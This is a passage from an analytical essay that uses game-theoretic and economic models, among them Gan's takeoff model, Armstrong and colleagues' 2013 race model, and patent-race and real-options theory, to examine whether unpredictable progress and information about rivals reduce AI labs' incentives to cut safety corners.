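Surprises can also be too rare to reduce the danger much, however large they are. Suppose that *σ* = 1, and that each lab also has a 5 percent chance of a breakthrough that puts it 20 units ahead. The standard deviation of a lab's progress rises from 1 to about 4.5, but the probability of disaster falls only from 82 percent to 80 percent. Normal noise with the same standard deviation would bring it down to 21 percent. The difference arises because in more than 90 percent of races either neither lab has the breakthrough or both do, and speed matters just as it did before. Making the breakthrough twice as large would change nothing, since it already decides any race in which only one lab has it.

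*How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) proves a general result about when luck reduces effort. Higher variance in luck does not always do so, though economists had tended to assume it did. It does for the distributions they usually study, such as the normal. The paper compares a triangular distribution, in which results near the middle are the most likely, with its reverse, in which extreme results are the most likely. The reverse has three times the variance, but two competitors facing it put in exactly as much effort. With two competitors, effort depends on the average density of the luck, ∫*f*(*x*)² d*x*, which measures how likely two independent draws are to land close together. For luck to reduce effort with any number of competitors and any set of prizes, it has to be more spread out everywhere, meaning that the distance between any two percentiles must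 be at least as large as before.

Rare leaps spread out only the extremes of the range of research outcomes, so jumps as rare as those in Grace's study of past technologies would do almost nothing to weaken the motive to cut corners, even if each one were enormous. Ordinary uncertainty about which of several projects will work, or which lab will finish a few months ahead, weakens it much more. The argument therefore gives much more support to the idea that unpredictability makes competition safer than to the idea that jumps do.

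### Three labs and a takeoff

When the three labs in Gan's model race, they finish the takeoff in 18 months instead of the 69 they would take under a common rule, and the contest for the prize explains most of the extra risk. The model represents luck with *κ*, which measures how decisive the contest is. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, so at *κ* = 0 a head start gives no advantage and the winner is random.

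With Gan's value of *κ* = 0.075, a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three labs are level. Drugov and Ryvkin explain that this formula gives the same odds as a tournament in which luck follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. At Gan's *κ*, each lab's luck has a standard deviation of about 17 months, which is nearly as long as the whole takeoff. Gan's labs race hard even though luck already matters a great deal.

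The table shows the effects of making the contest more or less decisive in the calibration. The research share is the fraction of each lab's computing power that goes into making AI more capable.

| Case | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
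| Prize is a lottery (*κ* = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Doubling the luck in research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, which supports the central argument. A rule that caps everyone's delay at 12 months cuts it to 47 percent. The unlimited common rule cuts it much further, but it nearly stops capability research for more than five years, and companies seem unlikely to agree to that.

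The labs keep racing because of what Gan calls a hurdle. A lab will accept one more month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger, measured as a reduction in the total hazard over the takeoff. For each of *N* racing labs the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers money now to money later, and *π* (not the number) is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. In the calibration this comes to about 8.3 percent a month. Impatience alone accounts for 0.25 points of it. Another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and the contest supplies the other 7.5.

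The hurdle depends on luck and the prize only through their product, so the catch from the two-lab example applies here too. Suppose a jump doubles the luck and also raises the prize's share from a half to three quarters. The hurdle falls to 6.4 percent, and the labs slow down, but by less than they would have with the same prize. In the baseline the winner gets four times as much as a loser, so the loser's share is again a quarter. If second place became worthless, luck would have to double to keep the hurdle unchanged.

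These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months, the 75 percent, the number of labs and the effect of a pause on safety all come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize is half of what the industry stands to gain, and that labs put half of their computing power into research. Nobody has measured *κ*. Gan chose the value that makes labs in the model race as fast as they do in the scenario, so the calibration can't show that real labs race because of the contest. It does show that if labs race that fast and the danger is that great, impatience and shared danger are not enough to explain their speed. If the starting risk were below about 12 percent, these two would be more than enough.

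A shorter takeoff makes the race worse. With *κ* unchanged, if the takeoff would last 9 or 12 months at the scenario's pace, labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe is 77 to 79 percent. If it would last 24 months, they put in 37 percent and the probability is 70 percent. At 36 months, the figures are 33 and 66 percent.

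Delay gives safety researchers time to learn, but it also means spending longer with a dangerous system. Gan assumes the total danger is the same however long the takeoff lasts, so a shorter takeoff has more danger per month, which makes hurrying through it more attractive. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes labs settle at a research share of 50 percent, because they would do better by going at full speed or almost stopping. The contest still accounts for about the same share of the extra risk from racing, whatever the length of the takeoff.

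This weakens the idea that sudden progress calms a race, but does not quite refute it. In Gan's model, the takeoff is short but smooth, and the labs know its path in advance. There are no random breakthroughs, and luck affects only who gets the prize. A takeoff that was both short and hard to predict might have a lower *κ*, and the effects of the shorter takeoff and the lower *κ* would oppose each other.

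Gan also shows that publishing research, like luck, can break the link between speed and winning. If every lab published its findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use what they published. Requiring more safety work reduces the risk less, because labs still compete to be first. When every lab has to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, racing labs raise their research share to 75 percent by taking computing power from their customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be about 4 percent.

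### Whether money can buy luck

In the two-lab example, a lab's speed has no effect on its luck. This may be the weakest assumption in the argument, because a lab can raise its chances of a lucky result by running more experiments.

Suppose each lab's progress is its single best result from a large number of experiments, and every experiment is equally likely to turn out best, whichever lab runs it. Then a lab's chance of winning is its share of all the experiments, however unpredictable each one is. If speed means running more experiments, and the danger grows with speed as before, the probability of disaster in equilibrium is (1 − *b*)/2, where *b* is the loser's share. A jump that takes the loser's share from a quarter to zero would raise that probability from 37.5 to 50 percent, with nothing to offset the increase.

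The result is less extreme if extra experiments bring diminishing returns, perhaps because labs try the most promising ideas first. If a lab had to run four times as many experiments to double its odds of beating its rival, the probability of disaster would be 33 percent when the loser gets nothing. The danger still wouldn't depend on how unpredictable each experiment was.

AI companies spend most of their research budgets on something other than the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and that only about 10 percent of it went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research and artificial training data. This estimate covers only one company in one year. Anthropic's figures are more recent but less detailed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing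 shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at least 66 percent of the company's computing bill of almost $9 billion for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

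AI agents make it easier to turn money into experiments. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that OpenAI's researchers now each use about $600 worth of AI a day and are running more experiments as a result. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that their use of coding agents has been doubling about every month. OpenAI warns that research has many bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these numbers.

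Some of the most useful ideas in AI took little computing power to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cataloged 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips could have developed about half of them. The team that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used a single machine with eight older chips. If a small team can have the decisive idea, spending more on experiments may add little to a lab's chance of having it first.

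But Barnett counted only the computing power reported for successful work. That leaves out the failed experiments that came before, and a richer lab can run more of those. The study also leaves out the secret methods of the largest companies. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the amount grew about 2.5 times a year, much faster than the cost of computing fell. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about a thousand H100s, which is a small fraction of what a leading lab owns but far more than most universities have.

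Computing power also affects how much an idea is worth once it is found. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models became thousands of times more efficient to train between 2017 and 2023. It attributes 88 percent of the gain it could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two ideas: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both are more valuable at larger scale. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The experiments used only small models and relied on extrapolation to large ones, so the 88 percent is a rough figure.

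Two ideas mattered so much that AI research seems to involve plenty of luck. But researchers at Google published the transformer, so every competitor could use it. Which company benefited most depended largely on who had the computing power and the will to scale it up. Luck in making discoveries that competitors can also use does little to discourage a lab from spending.

But a lab can raise more money without giving up any safety, so its motive to cut corners depends partly on how many more experiments cutting them would let it run. Gan's labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research and 5 percent into safety. If one of two such labs moved all of its safety computing into research, it could run a tenth more experiments than its rival, and its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 52 percent. Skipping tests may help more. A lab that would otherwise pause research for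 3 months of an 18-month race to run tests would get a fifth more time for experiments and a chance of about 55 percent. Whether a few percentage points are worth the risk depends on how much better winning is than losing and how close the lab thinks its rival is.

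## What labs know about their rivals

A lab's willingness to cut corners depends partly on where it thinks its rivals are. When progress follows a smooth trend, labs can easily work out who is ahead and by how much. A lab with a two-year lead has time to run every test, but it may feel it has no time for any if the lead is only two weeks. Researchers who have modeled this disagree about which reaction matters more.

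### A race that the leader always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

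Suppose two teams know everything about each other. The leader has a capability of 0.8, the follower has 0.5, and the loser's share is a quarter (*e* = 0.75). If both choose complete safety, the leader wins. But the follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, and a 70 percent chance of success is worth much more to it than a quarter share. The leader can win again with a tiny cut of its own. The follower then cuts further, and so does the leader, always keeping its safety 0.3 above the follower's.

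The labs stop cutting safety when the leader's safety is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.1. If the follower loses, it can expect a quarter of 0.4, which is 0.1. To win, it would have to cut its safety below 0.1, and it could then expect less than 0.1. So the leader wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. Nearly all of that risk comes from the threat of a rival that never builds anything.

The leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is the gap in capability. If the gap were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance of disaster would be 87 percent. If it were 0.75 or more, the leader would take no risk. If a jump in progress made second place worthless (*e* = 1), the original gap of 0.3 would lead to a 70 percent chance of disaster.

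Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no one's, not even their own. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*. Cutting corners can raise a team's score by at most 1. When *μ* is large, capabilities usually differ by more than that, so cutting corners seldom changes the winner. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

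| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. Giving up a small amount of safety *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), or at complete safety if that value is more than 1.

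A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). Weak teams give up the most safety because they expect to lose otherwise. This bunches the scores together, and a small cut in safety then lets a team overtake more potential rivals, so stronger teams cut safety too. Even the strongest possible team is no safer than both teams would be if they knew nothing.

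When both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races, and the chance of one falls in proportion to 1/*μ* as *μ* grows. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from both teams being weak, and the chance of that falls faster, in proportion to 1/*μ*². Public information is therefore worse when capability matters a lot. It can be better when capability matters less and enmity is low, because halving enmity from 1 doubles the leader's safety at any given capability gap under public information, but raises safety by only a third under private information.

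Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", and suggest that teams should share what they know when capability and enmity are low and otherwise keep it to themselves. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries that can choose a moratorium on superintelligence, cites a similar finding that a moratorium is stable more often when the countries are less sure of their relative positions.

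### The cliff

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online essay, traces this kind of result to the rule that the higher score always wins. In its worked example, the follower's chance of winning jumps from 0 to 100 percent when it cuts safety slightly more than it needs to match the leader's score. The essay calls this a cliff in the payoffs. Because a tiny loss of safety brings a large gain, some team always wants to make one more cut.

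The essay replaces the cliff with a chance of winning that rises smoothly with effort. A lab should then move money from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in the chance that its AI is safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

Suppose a lab has a 50 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, an 80 percent chance of building a safe AI. Moving some money from safety to capabilities would raise its chance of winning to 52 percent and lower its chance of building a safe AI if it wins to 76 percent. The first chance rises by 4 percent of its original value and the second falls by 5 percent, so the ratio of the loss to the gain is 1.25. The move is worthwhile only if this ratio is smaller than the share of the value of winning that the lab would lose by coming second. That share can't exceed 1 unless the lab would prefer a disaster to its rival's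 success, so the lab shouldn't move the money. If the same move raised its chance of winning to 55 percent, the ratio would be 0.5, and a lab that expected to lose three quarters of the value by coming second would make the move.

The right side also depends on how careful the rival is. If the rival's AI were twice as likely to be safe as the lab's own, and the loser's share were a half, the lab would lose nothing by coming second. Learning that a rival is cautious can therefore reduce the pressure to race, even when the two labs are level. Armstrong and colleagues looked only at what teams know about capability.

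Rohin Shah, who later became the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, commented that the essay explained the curse of information better than the original paper did. If the cliff is what rewards risk, anything that blurs it should make the race safer, including not knowing a rival's capability. Shah thinks such cliffs mostly don't exist, because nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. If he is right, giving labs a little more information about each other probably does no harm.

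On this view, labs' ignorance about their rivals in the 2013 model weakens the motive to cut corners, just as luck in research does. If luck already plays a large part, keeping labs ignorant weakens that motive only a little more.

Another commenter doubted that the prize at the end matters most, because a slightly stronger model brings a company money and staff right away. The pressure may instead come from hundreds of these small rewards. The essay's author replied that "(known) fast takeoffs might be safer" in that case, presumably because there would be fewer small rewards to compete for. That would be an argument for jumps that everyone can foresee, whereas the main argument favors unpredictable ones.

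### Close rivals and distant ones

Emery-Xu and colleagues tested how much of the information curse, in which labs take more risks when they know more about their rivals, remains when the leading lab is not certain to win. They added luck to the two-competitor version of Armstrong and colleagues' model. The two models are the same when the decisiveness *m*, which sets how much a lead matters relative to luck, is infinite.

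The table solves their equations for two states that know each other's capabilities, with enmity at 0.9.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Risk if states are level | Risk if one leads by 0.5 | Risk if one leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 17% | 9% |
| 6 | 63% | 46% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |
| Infinite (leader always wins) | 100% | 44% | 0% |

Luck changes the risk of disaster most in close races. Disaster is certain between evenly matched rivals if the leader always wins, but the risk is 26 percent at a decisiveness of *m* = 3, and the rivals take no risk when *m* is below about 2.2. When one state is far ahead, the risk is about 10 percent or less at any level of decisiveness.

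Revealing capabilities can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, because rivals who turn out to be far apart compete less and rivals who turn out to be close cut more corners. To see which effect is larger on average, Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the three information cases with enmity again at 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, which puts the two states within half a unit of each other in 57 percent of races. Private information is the most dangerous case when *m* is below 6, and public information is the most dangerous above 6. When *m* is close to zero, all three cases are safe.

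The extra risk from public information above 6 eventually disappears. With the same numbers, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49 percent risk for both private and public information when the leader always wins. In this example, openness therefore adds risk in races that are decisive but still involve some luck. With higher enmity or a wider spread of capability, openness is worse even without luck, as the first table shows.

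Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why luck improves safety more in open races. When the two states know they are close, a little luck greatly reduces the leader's chance of winning, so cutting safety helps much less and both states quickly do less of it. When each state knows only its own capability, much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble against a rival whose capability they don't know. The winner and loser are usually further apart in these races, so a little luck hardly changes either one's odds, and both change their behavior slowly.

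The curse still holds in part, since states that know nobody's capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own, at every level of decisiveness. But Emery-Xu and colleagues consider complete ignorance unrealistic, because states usually have some idea of how to build a new technology.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each state benefits less from its own caution, and the risk rises in all three information cases. When the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, and enmity is 0.9, each state keeps 45 percent less safety. With the numbers above and no luck, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44 and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 56 percent. This version seems closer to the real situation, because rival AI companies all release models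 along the way.

The threshold of *m* = 6 is hard to apply to AI companies, but its meaning is fairly concrete. In the model, accepting one more percentage point of disaster risk raises a state's odds of winning by about *m* percent. At *m* = 6, that takes the chance of winning from 50 to 51.5 percent. In the previous section's example, a lab could raise its chance from 50 to about 55 percent by skipping three months of tests. If skipping them adds a little over 3 points of risk, *m* is 6. If it adds more than 9 points, *m* is below 2.2, and two evenly matched labs would both run the tests.

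Labs act on the risk they perceive, so a lab that thinks its tests are mostly pointless will behave as if the race were highly decisive. Showing that lab how close its rival is would then be a bad idea, even if the tests were actually very useful.

In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that top AI labs regularly published their results and kept investing in safety, which the 2013 model did not predict. They think even moderate uncertainty about the technology is enough to explain this. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

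### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with weapons and space programs. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Soviet leaders hoped the United States would give up if it thought it was far behind, but they never showed the missiles. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it knew that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the buildup.

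But after the United States learned how far ahead it was, it still built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The account of the atomic bomb has the same problem. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the same account also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In both cases, learning that the rival was far behind did not slow the leader down much.

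Sputnik fits the model better. Each side knew that the other had a satellite program, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch in October 1957, he sped up the delayed American project. A test in December failed, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear program, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, without setting off a race.

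These cases mostly show how fast states built things and offer little evidence of how much safety they gave up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the cases don't test the model. In other models, too, a large gap can be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high.

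Laboratory evidence is limited too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a game in which 338 participants raced in pairs and could see their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1. When the race was level, participants who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to an unsafe choice if their rival had just made one. Players' positions in the race also had an effect, but it was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

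This suggests that people who see a rival cut corners become more likely to do the same, as the essay's formula would predict. However, the result comes from an exploratory analysis. Every participant could also see the rival, so the experiment can't show whether hiding that information would have made them more careful.

### Not knowing the rival and not knowing the technology

A lab may not know how strong its rivals are, or it may not know what additional effort will achieve. Armstrong and colleagues treat the second as ignorance of the lab's own capability. They wrote that AI researchers in 2013 were effectively in this position, because they knew their resources well enough but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work.

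Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about who will win a race from uncertainty about capabilities. In a race with low decisiveness, states may know exactly how capable they are and still not know who will win, because research involves luck. In the no-information case, they don't even know whether their resources help. Today's AI companies are much closer to the first case. They know a good deal about what more computing power and better data will do, though they may be badly wrong about when a particular advance will come.

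Unpredictable progress creates uncertainty about the technology, but labs can still tell where their rivals stand. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores surprised people at first, but in July 2026 anyone could see that Anthropic's best model was well ahead of OpenAI's on the standard setup. A surprising result can even reveal a rival's progress, as OpenAI found when it heard that Anthropic had solved a prestigious mathematical problem.

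The argument that unpredictability makes a race safer doesn't depend on labs being ignorant of each other, and may be stronger when they aren't. If progress is hard to predict and labs publish their results, the race has low decisiveness and public information, which Emery-Xu and colleagues find safer than low decisiveness and private information. Labs that respond to unpredictability with secrecy lose part of this benefit. Secrecy is more useful for safety when progress is predictable, enmity is high and rivals are likely to be close.

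Labs see each other's released models but not their latest ones. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues say in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. When companies are only weeks or months apart, such a delay can hide which one is ahead.

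Outside evaluators can learn more than rivals do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and to information about how fast they were progressing. The companies could remove non-public details about themselves or quietly drop out, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. METR therefore learned about all four companies without showing them who was ahead. This compromise is sensible if the race is highly decisive, but otherwise the companies may be missing information that would have calmed them.

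Hiding results also makes it harder for labs to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds if it speeds up secretly.

Even when models are public, labs can misjudge the gap between them. *how far behind are open models* compares open models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones on 17 tests. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and about 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. A closed lab that relied on the public tests would therefore estimate its lead at about half of what the private tests indicate. In the worked example of two teams, if both believed the gap was 0.15 when it was 0.3, the leader would set its safety at 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 80 percent.

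## Whether a lab that falls behind gives up, waits or gambles

The argument that luck weakens the motive to cut corners mainly concerns labs that are roughly level. A lab that knows it is behind may drop out, which could let the leader slow down and run its tests. It may instead wait and hope, or take risks it would never take if it were ahead. Economists have studied these choices since the early 1980s, mostly in patent races, and some of their results count against the idea that surprise calms a race.

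### How a small lead can end a race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, asked when a firm with a tiny head start can drive out its rival. In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery on a given day rises with the time it has already spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to make research profitable for one firm, but not for two. Research loses money at first, while discovery is unlikely, and pays off later.

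Suppose firm A starts a month before firm B. If both keep going, A is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. From then on A will never quit, so B can only lose money by staying. B can work this out on its first day, so it drops out immediately, even though the discovery is random and its chance of winning might have been almost as good as A's.

Luck in the final discovery is therefore not enough to keep B in the race. B needs some chance of overtaking A and becoming the favorite. The paper's next model gives B that chance by splitting research into two stages, an initial invention and then product development. If B is lucky with the initial invention, A may have to quit instead. Depending on the costs, B may stay in throughout, stay for a limited time, or still drop out at once.

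In the last model, progress doesn't depend on luck, but each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. In each period, a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a single step costs 5 and a double step costs 12. If the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the follower quits with a probability of 86 percent and otherwise takes a double step. The leader usually takes a double step in case the follower does. If the follower is two or more steps behind, it always quits, and the leader finishes one step at a time. Halving the delay halves the gap at which the follower quits, and with no delay the follower quits if it is behind at all.

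An AI race might become safer after the follower quits, because the pace would slow and the leader could spend the extra time on testing. If progress were predictable and results were open, a clear lead could make the follower quit. Sudden breakthroughs would prevent this by giving the follower a reason to stay, and so would secrecy, which creates the delay in the last model. Companies already create a similar delay by using unreleased AI models internally.

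But followers in the first two models quit only because the prize can't support two firms. If both firms could expect to profit, neither would quit, however far behind it was. In the last model, a follower quits because it can't catch up and second place pays nothing. AI companies earn revenue even when their products aren't the best, and they expect an enormous prize. The lead also changes hands. On ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic was well ahead of OpenAI in July 2026 and well behind it in September. Neither company seems likely to drop out because the other is a few months ahead, even if progress were perfectly predictable. A start-up or a government deciding whether to enter the race might be more easily discouraged.

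### Followers that slow down without quitting

Falling behind can also discourage a competitor without making it give up. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Harris and Vickers studied a race without luck and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added luck in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the follower stayed in the race but worked less hard than the leader, and efforts increased as the gap narrowed.

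Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, gives a numerical example of a similar race. Two firms must each complete three stages of research. A firm's effort sets its chance of completing a stage in the next short interval, and the cost of effort rises with its square. The table gives each firm's effort as a fraction of the value of the prize. Vickers calculates the 80 percent chance of winning, and the other chances follow from the efforts.

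| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 (level) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |

The effect of a surprise depends on which firm benefits. If the leader goes from two stages left to one while its rival has three, the firms' combined effort falls by about half, from 0.50 to 0.24. If a follower with two stages left catches up with a leader that has one, combined effort more than doubles, from 0.63 to 1.33. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also find that both firms speed up when the follower catches up.

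In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), competitors can make a risky move whose result varies widely. A follower that is not too far behind stays in the race because such a move might let it catch up. As the variation shrinks toward zero, even a tiny lead comes to decide the race. Luck can therefore keep an unequal race going, although it weakens the motive to hurry when competitors are level.

The two-lab example used earlier, in which *σ* is the standard deviation of each lab's luck, can show which effect is larger. If one lab leads by *d*, a small increase in either lab's speed changes its chance of winning at the rate

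e^(−*d*²/4*σ*²) / (2*σ*√π).

The table shows the gain from 0.1 more speed, in percentage points.

| Lead (*d*) | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 | *σ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the labs are level, more luck always makes hurrying less useful. When one is four units ahead, raising *σ* from 1 to 2 makes hurrying ten times as useful, because the outcome is in doubt again. A little more luck strengthens both labs' motive to cut corners when the lead *d* is more than about 1.4 times *σ*, and weakens it when the lead is smaller.

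In Gan's model, with two labs and Gan's value for the decisiveness of the contest, the turning point is a lead of about 21 months. The leading AI companies seem to be much closer together than that, and the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so more luck should still calm the race. If the contest were four times as decisive, though, the turning point would be about five months, and extra luck would encourage some of the labs further back. Nobody has measured this decisiveness, so the objection remains unresolved for those labs.

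These patent models don't include the possibility of a catastrophe. Effort in them means spending, which a lab can increase without giving up any safety. They show when a lab will compete harder, and it will probably do so partly by cutting back on safety tests.

### Why uncertainty can make waiting worthwhile

So far, uncertainty has kept followers competing, but in the theory of real options it gives a firm a reason to hold back. A firm that can make an irreversible investment now or later has something like a financial option, and it may lose money by investing too soon.

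Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 110 today, so investing now earns 10. In a year it will be worth either 170 or 50, with equal probability. A firm that waits to learn which will invest only if the value rises, so it earns either 70 or nothing, an average of 35. If the two possible values were 115 and 105, waiting would earn 10 on average, the same as investing now. (Both cases ignore interest.) The project's average value is 110 in both cases, so waiting is more valuable in the first only because the range is wider.

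Now suppose a rival could invest first and take everything. If the rival has more than a 71 percent chance of doing so within the year, waiting is worth less than 10, and the firm should invest now. The rival can make the same calculation, so each would like to invest just before the other does. In the simplest case, one of them invests as soon as the project is worth slightly more than it costs. Acting early only because a rival might act first is called pre-emption.

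*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000), an early version of an article published in 2002, combines the two forces. Two firms can each pay to start a research project. The value of the patent fluctuates at random, and a firm that has started makes the discovery at a random time. With an interest rate of 5 percent and no expected growth in the patent's value, the paper's formula implies that a lone firm should wait until the project is worth 1.4 times its cost if the patent's value fluctuates by about 10 percent a year, 1.9 times at 20 percent, and 3.3 times at 40 percent. When discovery comes almost immediately after a firm starts, so that the first to start nearly always wins, competition eliminates this delay, and one firm starts as soon as the project's value covers its cost.

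When discovery takes longer, two outcomes are possible. In one, a firm starts early for fear that the other will, and the rival follows later. In the other, both firms hold back for longer than a lone firm would and then start at the same moment. They wait because once one firm starts, the other has less to gain from waiting and follows sooner, so the leader's advantage doesn't last. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay together at a moderate pace until somebody breaks away and the sprint begins.

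Joint waiting becomes more likely as the patent's value becomes more volatile, and Weeds expects occasional jumps in value to have similar effects. In a related result, Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, find that when demand is highly uncertain, firms are more likely to wait for each other to go first than to race. Their result covers markets where copying may cost a different amount from inventing.

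These results support the claim that surprise calms a race, and they don't depend on how luck affects the odds of winning. However, the calm ends in a burst when both firms start research at once. Weeds also models firms deciding whether to begin research, whereas the AI companies began years ago. The closest equivalent today might be deciding whether to release a much more capable system or let it run AI research with little supervision.

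The firms in the model can also see each other start, and they hold back because a rival could respond quickly. A lab that could start a dangerous project in secret would have longer before its rival responded, and so more reason to go first. A lab that couldn't tell whether its rival had already started would also find it harder to wait, even if uncertainty about the value of the prize gave it a reason to.

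### Launching at a loss

The finance researcher David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the AGI race leaves no value in waiting. Two players can each launch AGI at a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, in which case it is worth *V*, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each player *D*. If the second player gets a share *S* of the value, the payoffs are

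first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

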